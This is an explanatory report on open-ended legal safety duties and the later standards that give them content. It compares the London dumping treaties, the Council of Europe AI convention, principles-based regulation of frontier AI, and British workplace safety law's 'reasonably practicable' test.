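# Open-ended safety duties and the technical standards that are meant to complete them

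## What an open-ended safety duty is and why its details are left for later

An open-ended safety duty is a legal obligation that sets a goal or a level of effort without specifying the measures that satisfy it. Treaties, workplace safety acts, pollution statutes and, more recently, laws on artificial intelligence (AI) contain such duties. The detail usually comes later, in a regulation, a code of practice or a technical standard, which is a document setting out the measures, tests or limits that meet a duty. A regulator, a standards body or the industry that has to comply may write that document.

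In a 1972 treaty on dumping waste at sea, governments pledged to "take all practicable steps to prevent the pollution of the sea". Suppose that one country put those words into a statute for chemical works on its coast, while its neighbour banned works from discharging water containing more than 5 milligrams of oil per litre (an invented figure). A manager in the neighbouring country can have a water sample tested and close a valve if the result is above 5. A manager who has to take all practicable steps needs to know what treatment equipment is on the market, what it costs, what other works have installed, and what an inspector or a judge would expect of her if something went wrong. If she did nothing, it would at first be hard for anyone to show that she had broken the law.

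The numerical limit also has a weakness, because it covers only the pollutant it names. A plant that keeps its oil below 5 milligrams but discharges mercury has complied with the limit, though nobody could seriously say it has taken all practicable steps.

Most legal wording falls between these extremes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on regulating advanced AI, treats specificity as a spectrum and places each requirement on it separately, since a single law can be vague about one thing and exact about another. British-derived safety law often asks for what is "reasonably practicable", which means an employer has to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. European laws often refer to the "state of the art", meaning the best methods currently established in a field, so what they require changes as the field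 does. Both phrases narrow the manager's inquiry, but she still has to carry it out.

### Deferral and the force of the later document

Deferral means enacting the duty first and leaving its detailed content to later documents. Legislators do this because they often do not know which measures work, and because the measures may change faster than a parliament can amend a statute. A less respectable reason is that legislators can usually agree on a goal even when they cannot agree on a numerical limit.

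Deferring the details creates an interim period between the day a duty takes effect and the day its technical standards exist. Some laws have a fallback rule that sets what applies if the standards are late or never appear. Without one, firms and inspectors have little more than the duty's general wording to guide them, as at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where 29 men died in 2010.

Once the document exists, its effect depends on its legal force. There are five common arrangements.

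| Legal force | A firm that follows the document | A firm that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Meets that requirement | Breaks the law |
| Presumption of conformity | Counts as having met the duty, unless someone shows otherwise | May still comply, but has to demonstrate it by other means |
| Evidence in court | Can point to the document in its defence | Gives a prosecutor evidence that it breached the duty |
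| Comply or explain | Has nothing more to do | Has to give its reasons |
| None | Gains no legal protection | Faces no legal consequence |

Regulations issued by a ministry or agency normally belong in the top row. The presumption of conformity is mainly a European device. It applies to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. An approved code of practice, the usual British instrument, is regulator-endorsed guidance that a court may use as evidence of what the duty required. Listed companies know "comply or explain" from corporate governance codes.

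Regulators also improvise, as the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, did in the 2000s when it began to "confirm" guidance that trade associations had written. According to *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), a firm could use this guidance as a "shield" against enforcement, though without a formal guarantee. The FSA would not use it as a "sword" against firms that did something else, so the guidance put no pressure on them to follow it.

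Whether an open-ended duty affects anyone's conduct on a given day therefore turns on five questions:

1. Who writes the detail?
2. By when?
3. What applies in the meantime?
4. What legal force does the detail have?
5. Who checks compliance?

The answers affect one another. A deadline has little force unless a fallback rule applies when the drafters miss it, and a presumption of conformity is worth more to a firm that expects an inspection. Who writes the standard matters because an industry committee may know the technology best and also have the strongest interest in a lenient one.

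### When it pays to fix the detail in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the question in economic terms. Somebody has to find out what level of care is appropriate. Lawmakers who write a detailed rule pay for that inquiry once, before anyone acts. Under an open-ended duty, each firm pays for its own inquiry, and a court or regulator may have to repeat it afterwards to judge what the firm did. (Kaplow calls an open-ended duty a "standard", as is usual in legal theory; he does not mean a technical document.) Detailed rules therefore become more attractive as more people have to apply the same law to similar situations.

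In an invented example, writing detailed rules costs 10 million and each firm then spends 0.2 million complying with them, while under an open duty each firm spends 2 million working out what the duty requires. With 5 firms, the open duty costs 10 million and the rules cost 11 million. With 5,000 firms, the open duty costs 10 billion and the rules cost about 1 billion. For *n* firms, the open duty costs 2*n* million and the rules cost 10 + 0.2*n* million, so the rules are cheaper when there are six or more firms.

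Frequent rewriting changes the result. Suppose the technology moves so fast that officials have to write the rules five times, and firms spend 0.2 million on each new edition.

| Number of firms | Open duty (millions) | Rules written once (millions) | Rules written five times (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 55 |
| 20 | 40 | 14 | 70 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,010 | 5,050 |

The break-even point rises from about 6 firms to 50, so the open duty becomes cheaper for an industry of 20 firms. This assumes that a firm interprets the duty once and can rely on its answer. If the change that outdates the rulebook also outdates each firm's private analysis, the open duty also costs five times as much, and the break-even point returns to about 6 firms. Fast-moving technology favours an open duty only where the firms' answers last longer than the government's would, or where firms can update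 them more cheaply.

Deferring the details can incur both costs. With 20 firms, the industry would spend 40 million interpreting the bare duty during the interim period, and writing and complying with the later rules would cost another 14 million. The total of 54 million is more than either pure approach costs when officials write the rules only once. A firm that expects the details within a year or two can save its 2 million by waiting. If the inspectors also wait, firms can spend nothing on the duty in the interim, but the duty won't change what they do.

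The sums also leave out the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply in advance what it requires, so a duty that is expensive to interpret may reduce safety as well as raise spending on lawyers. He also distinguished when the details are decided from how detailed they are. Lawmakers can fix a complicated scheme in advance, and a court can later give an open duty a very simple meaning. Comparing a crude speed limit with a judge's careful weighing of every circumstance confuses these two choices.

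### The case for starting AI regulation with principles

Schuett and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable that exist. They use "principle" for an open-ended requirement, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and "rule" for a specific one, such as an obligation to run a prescribed test before release.

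They base their position on a review of nine safety practices, asking how precisely each can be specified today. They think reporting to government can be specified quite precisely, because officials know which categories of information they want and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Arrangements for reporting ordinary software vulnerabilities can borrow from established schemes. Security against model theft falls in the middle, because AI-specific attacks are poorly understood but national security agencies know a great deal about sophisticated intruders.

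Rules for testing a model for dangerous capabilities are among the vaguer ones. Testers have to use further training, added tools or careful prompts to draw out abilities that the model does not show by default, and the developer's staff know best which techniques work on their model. Schuett and colleagues take a similar view of safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they apply at each level. Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capability, so legislators who fixed the thresholds in law would be guessing.

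Policymakers should begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, and write specific rules for the few things that are already clear enough. They should have regulators and independent third parties monitor developers' compliance closely. This could involve requiring developers to submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and perhaps stationing officials permanently in developers' offices. Policymakers should also urgently build up regulators' expertise. The regime should probably become more rule-based as good practice emerges and regulators gain capacity.

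The chapter is unusually open about what this advice depends on. It lists seven assumptions:

- (A) Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- (B) Many safety practices are still in their infancy.
- (C) Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones, because they employ many of the leading researchers and have full access to the models.
- (D) Developers' incentives do not match the public interest, since competition pushes them to spend too little on safety.
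- (E) Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- (F) Regulators are nevertheless better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules themselves.
- (G) Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, because they are few and rich.

Assumption (G) puts the industry in the top row of the invented table, where interpretation costs little in total because so few firms have to do it. The authors concede that assumption (D) could support either side, because companies with poor incentives will exploit a vague principle but will also tick boxes and look for loopholes in a detailed rule. They accept that rules would be preferable if adequate safety measures existed and lawmakers could describe them, if people outside the companies could innovate on safety about as well as those inside, or if legal certainty were a main aim of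 the policy.

American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements for power plants and moving towards principles from the 1990s, after the accident at Three Mile Island and complaints about the burden on operators. According to the chapter, the order could differ because nuclear technology came out of the military, and the first regulators therefore knew more than the industry did.

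Events of 2025 and 2026 bear on several of the assumptions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a test of (B) because it wrote down some of what the chapter had considered too new to prescribe. Developers' revisions to their own safety frameworks are evidence on (D), because a company that loosens a commitment when a rival has not made it is behaving as (D) predicts. The European standards for high-risk AI, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were already drafting when the chapter appeared, have run late. That fits (E) and suggests that the shortage of expertise or time extends beyond government. On (G), the chapter names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of a "handful" of frontier developers. More companies now train models close to the frontier, which weakens the argument from small numbers. Assumption (F) is the hardest to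 check from outside, because checking it requires a regulator that has examined a developer's safety case and been willing to reject it.

### The advantage of the better-informed firm

Together, (D) and (E) raise the objection that a vague duty favours whichever side knows more, which in frontier AI is the company. What is practicable depends on costs and technical possibilities that the company knows and the regulator does not. A developer can report that a safeguard would be ruinously expensive, or would not work on its model, and an official without access to the model has no good way to dispute this. A numerical limit removes most of that advantage, because it applies whatever the company claims about its costs.

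None of the seven paradoxes in Black's study of principles in financial regulation is quite this one, but the closest concerns enforcement. An official who applies a principle depends on the firm to accept the official's reading of it. That may not be a problem with a well-disposed firm, but Black argues that detailed rules work better with a sceptical one. Such a firm can argue at length about what "a safe system of work" requires, but has much less to argue about when a rule gives the size of its fire doors. She also reports a finding by the regulation scholar Robert Baldwin that negotiation over principles suits firms that are well informed and well intentioned, while bright-line rules suit firms that are neither. Schuett and colleagues describe a frontier developer as well informed but with poor incentives, so it fits neither of Baldwin's types.

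The same weakness can appear inside the firm. A compliance officer who has only a principle to cite must win an argument to stop a colleague's plan, whereas a clear rule would let the officer refuse it. Black cites a survey by the accountancy firm PwC in which 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of the compliance role was a significant hurdle. She also warns that once staff treat a possible breach as a risk to manage, they no longer ask whether a course of action is right, but whether they are "likely to be able to get away with it".

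Yet her best example of enforcement went against a firm that knew far more than its regulator. Five traders at Citigroup in London built a program that placed sell orders simultaneously across several European markets. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds and bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices. No rule prohibited this, because nobody had imagined it. In 2005 the FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit. It relied on two principles alone, one on due care and diligence and one on responsible management and adequate risk controls. An open-ended duty can therefore be enforced without a technical standard to support it. But the FSA had conspicuous damage as evidence, since the trades had disrupted several markets for days and shut at least one. A regulator that has to act before an AI system causes harm would have no such evidence.

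Vagueness can also make firms more cautious than a principle demands, as Black describes in firms that could not tell what the FSA would accept. When the FSA told firms to treat customers fairly, they combed officials' speeches for hints and hired consultants, who sold them broadly similar systems. The effect of a principle seems to depend largely on how strictly the regulator enforces it. If the regulator punishes every misjudgement, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves and the principles will not survive, but if it hardly ever acts, the principles lose credibility. Political support affects how strict the regulator is, because a firm accused under a principle can complain that the regulator is making up the law after the event, and a regulator without backing may then prefer to leave the firm alone.

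Replacing every principle with a rule would not remove these difficulties either. Black argues that, past a certain point, added precision creates more gaps and inconsistencies and so makes the law less certain. She favours a tiered approach, with detailed rules under the principles where they help and principles to cover whatever the rules miss. After the financial crisis, Black (2010) wrote in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* that the reputation of principles-based regulation had taken "a severe battering", and that detailed rules had not fared much better.

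Schuett and colleagues' second and third recommendations respond to the objection that firms are better informed than regulators. Close oversight and expert regulators are meant to narrow that gap. But a legislature can enact a principle in a single vote, while inspectors, access to models and technical staff require years of funding. If a government adopts the principle and postpones the rest, it leaves the company to decide what its own duty means.

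## Treaties: the ocean dumping pledge of 1972 and the Council of Europe's AI convention

The *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (1972), usually called the London Convention, contains both a general principle and detailed provisions. In Article I, governments pledged to "take all practicable steps to prevent the pollution of the sea" by dumping. New Zealand's legislators later used the phrase "all practicable steps" in workplace safety law. Under Article II, each country is to take effective measures according to its "scientific, technical and economic capabilities". If the treaty had stopped there, a government whose ships were dumping drums of solvent in the Atlantic could have defended the practice by saying that it had no incinerator and could not afford one.

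### Permits and lists

The treaty defines dumping as deliberately disposing of waste at sea from ships, aircraft or platforms, so the definition excludes waste from a factory pipe that runs into the sea. Article IV prohibits dumping without a permit, and the annexes determine whether a waste can have a permit and, if so, which kind it needs.

Annex I is the black list of things nobody may dump. It includes mercury and cadmium compounds, organohalogens (a family that covers many pesticides and solvents), persistent plastics, high-level radioactive waste and materials made for chemical or biological warfare. Annex II is the grey list of substances, such as arsenic, lead and cyanides, that may be dumped only with a special permit from a national authority. Everything else needs only a general permit, according to an overview by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency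 that runs the treaty's secretariat.

Before issuing any permit, an official must consider the factors in Annex III, which include the amount of waste, its toxicity and persistence, the depth and currents at the site, and whether some method of treatment or disposal on land is practically available. The annex doesn't weight these factors or set a threshold for approval, so two conscientious officials could study the same barge of sludge, reach opposite decisions and both comply. The black list is also imprecise, because it exempts wastes that contain mercury, cadmium and several other listed substances only as "trace contaminants", without specifying how much counts as a trace.

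Even so, the permit makes an inspector's job much easier. She can ask the captain to show it and test his cargo for mercury, without having to judge whether his government did everything practicable.

### How the parties tightened the lists

The negotiators expected the lists to change and made them easy to amend. A two-thirds majority of the countries present at a meeting can alter an annex on scientific or technical grounds. After 100 days, the change binds every party except those that have declared they cannot accept it.

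The parties used this procedure in November 1993 to ban the dumping of low-level radioactive waste, phase out the dumping of industrial waste by the end of 1995 and ban the burning of industrial waste at sea. The amendments took effect in February 1994. Russia, which had dumped liquid radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan weeks before the vote, used its right to object to the radioactive waste ban and did not accept it until 2005. This right makes the procedure fast because an unwilling country can stay out, but that country may be the one doing the dumping.

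In 1996 the parties agreed a separate treaty, the *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* or London Protocol, which they intend to replace the Convention eventually. It prohibits all dumping except of wastes on a "reverse list". The original list had seven entries:

- dredged material
- sewage sludge
- fish waste
- vessels and platforms
- inert geological material
- organic material of natural origin
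- bulky items, mainly of steel and concrete, from places such as small islands that have no other outlet

All of these still need a permit.

The two treaties differ most over a waste that nobody foresaw when drafting them. Under the Convention as first agreed, a country could license dumping a new chemical residue until two-thirds of a meeting voted to list it, whereas under the Protocol, dumping the same residue is illegal until two-thirds vote to allow it. Storing captured carbon dioxide beneath the seabed required such a vote, which the parties held in 2006. In 2022 they removed sewage sludge from the list of permitted wastes. That change took effect in January 2023 for all parties except Canada, China and Finland, which had said they could not yet accept it.

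Changing the Protocol's articles is far slower, because two-thirds of all parties must formally accept an amendment before it binds anyone. In 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to let countries export carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. Fifteen years later, 11 of the 55 parties had accepted it and 37 were needed, according to the governing bodies' *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting and the Nineteenth Meeting* (2024). Only six had accepted a 2013 amendment to regulate marine geoengineering, such as fertilising the ocean so that plankton absorb more carbon. The 2013 amendment still lacked enough acceptances after the parties' 2025 meeting, according to an account by the carbon capture research programme IEAGHG (2025).

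The parties have nevertheless continued to write the detail. In October 2026 they adopted frameworks for assessing research into three geoengineering methods, as PortNews reported in *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). The assessment method is ready before enough governments have accepted the duty, which is the reverse of agreeing a duty and deferring the detail.

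The Protocol took almost ten years to enter into force, in March 2006, and the Convention continued to apply in the meantime. Countries that had not joined the Convention by the end of 1996 could claim up to five years to adjust if they joined the Protocol within five years of its entry into force, by 2011. While adjusting, they still had to prohibit dumping without a permit and use their best efforts to bring their permits into line with the assessment rules, and they got no grace period for radioactive waste or incineration. Few of the other laws in this report cover the interim period so carefully.

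### Taking a harbour's mud through the assessment

Annex 2 of the Protocol sets out the assessment that has to come before a permit. Dredged material, which makes up most of what countries still license for dumping, shows how it works. Suppose a port wants to deepen its approach channel and take 200,000 cubic metres of silt out to sea, and the silt contains cadmium from a metal-plating works upstream. (The port and all its figures are invented.)

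The assessment starts with prevention. A factory applying to dump its own waste would have to examine whether it could change its product, process or raw materials. A port does not produce the mud it dredges, so the goal for dredged material is to find and control the source of the contamination. The permitting authority and the agency that licenses the plating works would work together to cut the cadmium in the plant's effluent. The contaminated silt is already in the channel, so Annex 2 allows the port to manage it at sea or on land until the source is controlled.

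The port must next show that it has considered the alternatives to dumping in this order: re-using the silt, recycling it elsewhere, destroying the hazardous constituents, treating the silt to reduce them and, last, disposal. The authority must refuse a permit if the port could re-use, recycle or treat the material without "undue risks" or "disproportionate costs". If turning the silt into construction fill would cost 2 million more than dumping it, someone has to decide whether that is disproportionate, because Annex 2 gives no ratio. The question of what is practicable remains, but it now arises at one step of the procedure, after the port has had to write down its alternatives and their costs.

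The port also has to describe the silt's composition, toxicity and persistence. If it has sampled too little for anyone to assess the effects properly, it is not allowed to dump the silt at sea. An applicant therefore gains nothing by staying ignorant of its own waste, which removes one advantage it would otherwise have as the better-informed party.

The authority then compares the results with its national Action List, which must set an upper level for each listed substance and may also set a lower one. For cadmium, for example, the upper level might be 5 milligrams per kilogram and the lower level 1 milligram per kilogram.

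| Cadmium in the silt (mg/kg) | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | No dumping, unless management techniques make the silt acceptable |
| Between 1 and 5 | More detailed assessment before any decision |
| Below 1 | Little environmental concern |

The port's silt contains 3, so it needs further tests, perhaps on how worms and shellfish fare in it. The port also has to study the proposed site and state what it expects to happen there, for example that the silt will smother life on the seabed within 500 metres but will not reach the oyster beds. Annex 2 calls this statement an "impact hypothesis". The authority should drop the option if there is too little information to predict the effects, and should not issue the permit if the comparison shows that another method is better. A permit has to specify the material, the site, the dumping method and the monitoring that will test the hypothesis.

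The parties have written further guidelines for each category of waste on how to carry out these steps. The guidelines are not binding, but Annex 2 is, because it is part of the treaty. Neither sets numerical limits, since each country draws up its own Action List. The list's upper level "should" avoid acute or chronic effects on human health or sensitive marine organisms, which leaves national scientists considerable discretion. Countries must follow the same procedure but can reach different results, so the same silt might be acceptable in one country's port and too dirty in another's a hundred kilometres along the coast.

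### How many countries report

Every party must report its permits each year so that other countries know about them. A party that issued none must still file a "nil" report, according to IMO's *Reporting requirements*. By the 2024 meeting, 42 of the two treaties' 101 parties had reported for 2021 and 30 had reported for 2022. Fifty-one parties had filed nothing for any year from 2018 to 2022.

Some of those 51 may have had nothing to report, and late reports will raise the figure for 2022. But reporting was already a problem in 2004, when the parties approved a strategy to improve it, according to the London Convention's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Consultative Meeting*. The strategy included an electronic form and letters from the chairman to ministers. World Ports' *Global Shipping Regulators Warn of Negative Impacts of Marine Geoengineering* reports that the rate was still below the parties'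 targets in 2025, and that the causes under discussion included language barriers and an awkward online reporting system.

Parties to the Protocol, the stricter treaty, report more often than countries that belong only to the Convention. For 2021, 32 Protocol parties reported (about 58%, based on October 2024 membership), compared with 10 Convention-only parties (about 22%). The Protocol may not explain the whole difference, because a country with a working marine agency is probably more likely both to join and to report.

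Betsy Valente, then chair of the governing bodies, said the treaties ended the uncontrolled dumping of earlier decades, Sustainability ME News reported. She may well be right about the large industrial programmes that the 1993 amendments prohibited, but the reports are not enough to establish whether she is. At the 2024 meeting of the London Convention and London Protocol, the American delegation complained that the low reporting rate made it hard to track whether countries were carrying out the treaties.

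At the same meeting, Greenpeace asked whether anyone had reported the disposal in Mauritian waters of the remains of the *Wakashio*, a Panamanian-flagged ship run by a Japanese company. Japan replied that it could not issue a permit because the vessel that did the dumping had not flown the Japanese flag. Even when the rule on permits is clear, states can still disagree about which of them should have issued one.

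Enforcement against a government is gentler still. After reviewing a party's compliance, the other parties may offer it "advice, assistance or cooperation". One state can take another to arbitration, but a state joining the Protocol can declare that disputes with it over two principles may go to arbitration only with its consent. One is the precautionary approach, which requires preventive measures when there is reason to expect harm, even without conclusive proof. The other is that polluters should pay. The opt-out covers nothing else, which suggests that governments were more willing to let arbitrators apply the specific rules than the open-ended ones.

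Shipowners and ports must follow national law, and in many countries a treaty has no effect on them until the legislature passes a statute. IMO's *Revised Guidance on the National Implementation of the London Protocol* lists which obligations need binding national rules, but it is only guidance and leaves interpretation to the parties.

### Due diligence in the international courts

International judges have said little about the London Convention's pledge, but they have interpreted similar duties elsewhere. They rely mainly on due diligence, an obligation to make a serious effort, which they judge by what a responsible government would do in the circumstances. A state can meet this obligation even if it fails to prevent the harm.

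The leading statement came in February 2011 from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The small Pacific state of Nauru had sponsored a company that wanted to explore for minerals on the deep seabed, and it worried about what it would owe if the company caused damage. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a sponsoring state to "ensure" that its contractor obeys the rules. The chamber decided that the state must use adequate means and make the best possible efforts to secure compliance, but does not have to guarantee it. The state must also pass laws and supervise the contractor, because a contract alone is not enough.

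The chamber called due diligence a variable concept. Measures that are diligent today may fall short once scientific knowledge advances, and riskier activities demand more care. It also made the precautionary approach part of the duty, so a state may not ignore plausible signs of danger on the grounds that the evidence is incomplete.

The chamber used technical rules more boldly. The 2010 regulations on mining one kind of deposit required sponsoring states to apply "best environmental practices", but the 2000 regulations on another kind did not. The chamber concluded that states had become convinced of the general need for such practices, and it read them into the due diligence obligation, including for the deposits covered by the 2000 regulations.

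In May 2024 the full tribunal applied this reasoning to climate change, at the request of a group of small island states. The law of the sea convention requires states to take all "necessary" measures against marine pollution, using the best practicable means at their disposal and in accordance with their capabilities. The judges found that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution. They also held that necessary measures must be determined objectively, not simply chosen by each government. That determination rests mainly on the best available science, especially the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and on international rules and standards such as the 1.5°C temperature goal in the Paris Agreement. Because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high, the judges set a stringent standard of diligence. They rejected the argument that complying with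 the Paris Agreement is enough to meet a state's obligations.

The International Court of Justice reached a similar position in July 2025, in an opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. It too relied on the IPCC for the science and called for stringent diligence. It said that both binding and non-binding norms help to define diligent conduct. The court gave more weight than the tribunal had to following the agreed rules. In its view, a state that complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties, as the court interprets them, has probably complied in substance with its general duty to prevent environmental harm, but compliance is not conclusive.

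That comes close to a presumption of conformity, though a weaker one than a European manufacturer gets from a harmonised standard. In all three opinions, agreed standards help judges decide what an open-ended duty requires, and scientific evidence can lead them to require more than states have agreed. The duty therefore still has content if governments decline to write the detail.

Advisory opinions are a limited substitute for a written technical standard. They do not bind states, and courts can issue them only on request. The judges who advised on climate change could also draw on decades of IPCC assessments that governments had approved. A court would have much less to work with on a subject where experts still disagree about the basic measurements.

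The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires national dumping laws to be no less effective than the global rules and standards. According to IMO guidance, a state may meet its obligation to legislate by implementing the London Protocol.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, the first AI treaty intended to be legally binding. The main safety duty, in Article 16, requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

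Under Article 16, those measures must take account of how severe and how likely the harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also include consulting the people affected and testing a system before its first use. Each party must assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty names no use that a party has to ban, so it has no equivalent of the London Convention's black list. Like Annex III of that convention, Article 16 lists things to consider but sets no minimum standard to meet.

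The treaty's scope is also looser than Article 16 suggests. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

In November 2024 the committee that had drafted the treaty adopted HUDERIA, a method for carrying out the assessments. For example, a welfare office might want software to score benefit claims for fraud. Officials would begin with a context-based risk analysis, asking what the system does, what data it uses and whose rights it could affect. They would then consult the people affected, here claimants and the groups that represent them. In the risk and impact assessment they would consider how badly a wrongly stopped payment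 would hurt a family, how many families it could happen to, whether the office could undo the damage and how likely the error is. Finally, they would write a mitigation plan, perhaps requiring a caseworker to review each flagged claim before any payment stops, and revisit the whole analysis as the system changed.

These steps are not unlike those for the harbour's mud. The main difference is their legal force.

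| Question | London Protocol | Council of Europe AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | The parties together, in the annexes; each country sets its own Action List | Each country, with HUDERIA available as a model |
| By when? | The annexes came with the treaty | No deadline |
| What applies in the meantime? | The 1972 Convention, for its members; newcomers given time to adjust still had to prohibit dumping without a permit | The general duty in Article 16 |
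| What force does the assessment method have? | Binding | None; countries may adapt it or use another |
| Who checks? | National permit authorities; yearly reports to the other parties | National oversight bodies; a report within two years of joining, then periodically |

The treaty enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. By the autumn of 2025 no signatory had ratified it, so Article 16 did not yet bind anyone. Some may have ratified it since.

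In March 2024, before the text was final, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that countries would apply such general provisions differently. HUDERIA could have reduced the problem, but parties do not have to use it, make their own methods compatible with it or recognise assessments made in other countries. One government might clear the fraud-scoring software after a short questionnaire while its neighbour demanded months of testing, and both could say they had complied with Article 16. A company selling the software in both countries might have to pay for two assessments, and claimants in the country that used the questionnaire would get less protection.

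Defenders of the AI convention can argue that a looser text was needed to get countries with such different legal systems to sign. They can also point out, correctly, that the London Protocol leaves countries to choose their own limits. But a Protocol party has to follow the prescribed steps, and some findings oblige it to refuse a permit, such as a finding that a waste is too poorly described to assess. No finding in a HUDERIA assessment obliges a government to keep a system out of use. The convention's parties could bring it closer to the Protocol by agreeing to follow HUDERIA, or their courts could start to treat the method as evidence of what diligence requires, much as the International Court of Justice treats non-binding norms. Both depend on enough governments using HUDERIA for it to become normal practice.

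## Workplace safety in Britain and New Zealand

Unlike a treaty, a workplace safety act binds employers directly, and inspectors and criminal courts enforce it. Britain passed such an act in 1974 and New Zealand in 1992, both following the advice of a British committee that reported in 1972. Its chairman, Alfred Robens, was a former Labour minister who had run the nationalised coal industry through the 1960s.

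The Robens committee started from figures of about 1,000 deaths at work and half a million injuries in Great Britain each year, according to Spence's *Reflections on Robens* (2022). Several inspectorates enforced a confusing mix of statutes, many of them aimed at one hazard or one kind of workplace, and about a fifth of the workforce fell outside all of them. The committee's work led to the creation of a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), where Spence was once chief statistician.

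The committee wanted to replace these statutes with broad duties that an employer could apply to any hazard. It did not expect the duties to work alone. The Pike River Royal Commission's *Major change is required*, a chapter of the 2012 report on New Zealand's mine explosion, lists three conditions from the Robens report that it considered especially relevant:

- Employers should get more prescriptive guidance in regulations and codes of practice that officials can easily amend, including some for particular industries such as mining.
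- Workers should help to design and monitor safety policies.
- A single-purpose regulator should run the system from outside any government department. In a department, Robens thought, responsibility drifts upwards to senior officials and ministers who have other things to worry about.

Some politicians thought the report trusted employers too much. According to the historian Mike Esbester, the Labour peer Lady Summerskill said it would delight "every irresponsible employer of labour" because such employers used the voluntary approach to escape their obligations. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974 anyway, and HSE opened on 1 January 1975.

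### The gross disproportion test

The Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of an underground road gave way and killed a miner. The court had to decide whether the Board could reasonably have made the road secure. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The mine owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

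An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a safeguard if its benefits exceed its costs. The British test presumes that the employer will adopt the safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains to new inspectors. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test.) Suppose a machine guard costs £30,000 and would prevent injuries worth £20,000. The employer may well have to fit it even though it fails the cost-benefit analysis, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is not obviously a gross disproportion.

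The employer also bears the burden of proof, including in criminal trials under section 40 of the Act. Once the prosecution has shown that the work exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This reduces the advantage that a vague duty gives the employer as the better-informed side, because an employer that withholds its figures will lose.

HSE tells its inspectors to ignore a firm's size and finances when they judge whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable. A measure that is reasonably practicable for a large, profitable firm is therefore also reasonably practicable for a small, struggling one with the same risk and the same costs. The London Convention, by contrast, adjusted its requirements to each country's "economic capabilities". The age of a plant does matter in Britain, because adding a safeguard to an old factory can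 cost much more than designing it into a new one. The old factory may then lawfully run at a higher risk.

### What a company should spend to prevent an explosion

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* includes a worked example of a chemical plant with a 25-year lifetime and a process that could explode. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 per year, and an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The company wants to know how much it could reasonably be required to spend to eliminate the risk.

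The chance of an explosion over 25 years is about 1 in 4,000. The method multiplies the number of people in each group by a money value for the harm, and then by that chance. The money values date from 2003.

| Harm | People | Value per person | Total if the plant explodes | Total × 1/4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 | £2,072 |
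| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 | £15 |
| All | 360 | | £37,134,000 | £9,283 |

An ordinary analysis would limit spending to the benefit of £9,283. To allow for gross disproportion, HSE multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor". It uses 10 here because the consequences would be severe, and says a higher factor is unlikely. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000, and would have to justify using a smaller factor.

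A limit of about £93,000 is low for preventing an accident that could kill 20 people. It depends heavily on the estimated accident rate of 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were three times as high, the limit would be about £279,000, and HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Showing that a safeguard costs slightly more than the limit is therefore not a compelling case for leaving it out.

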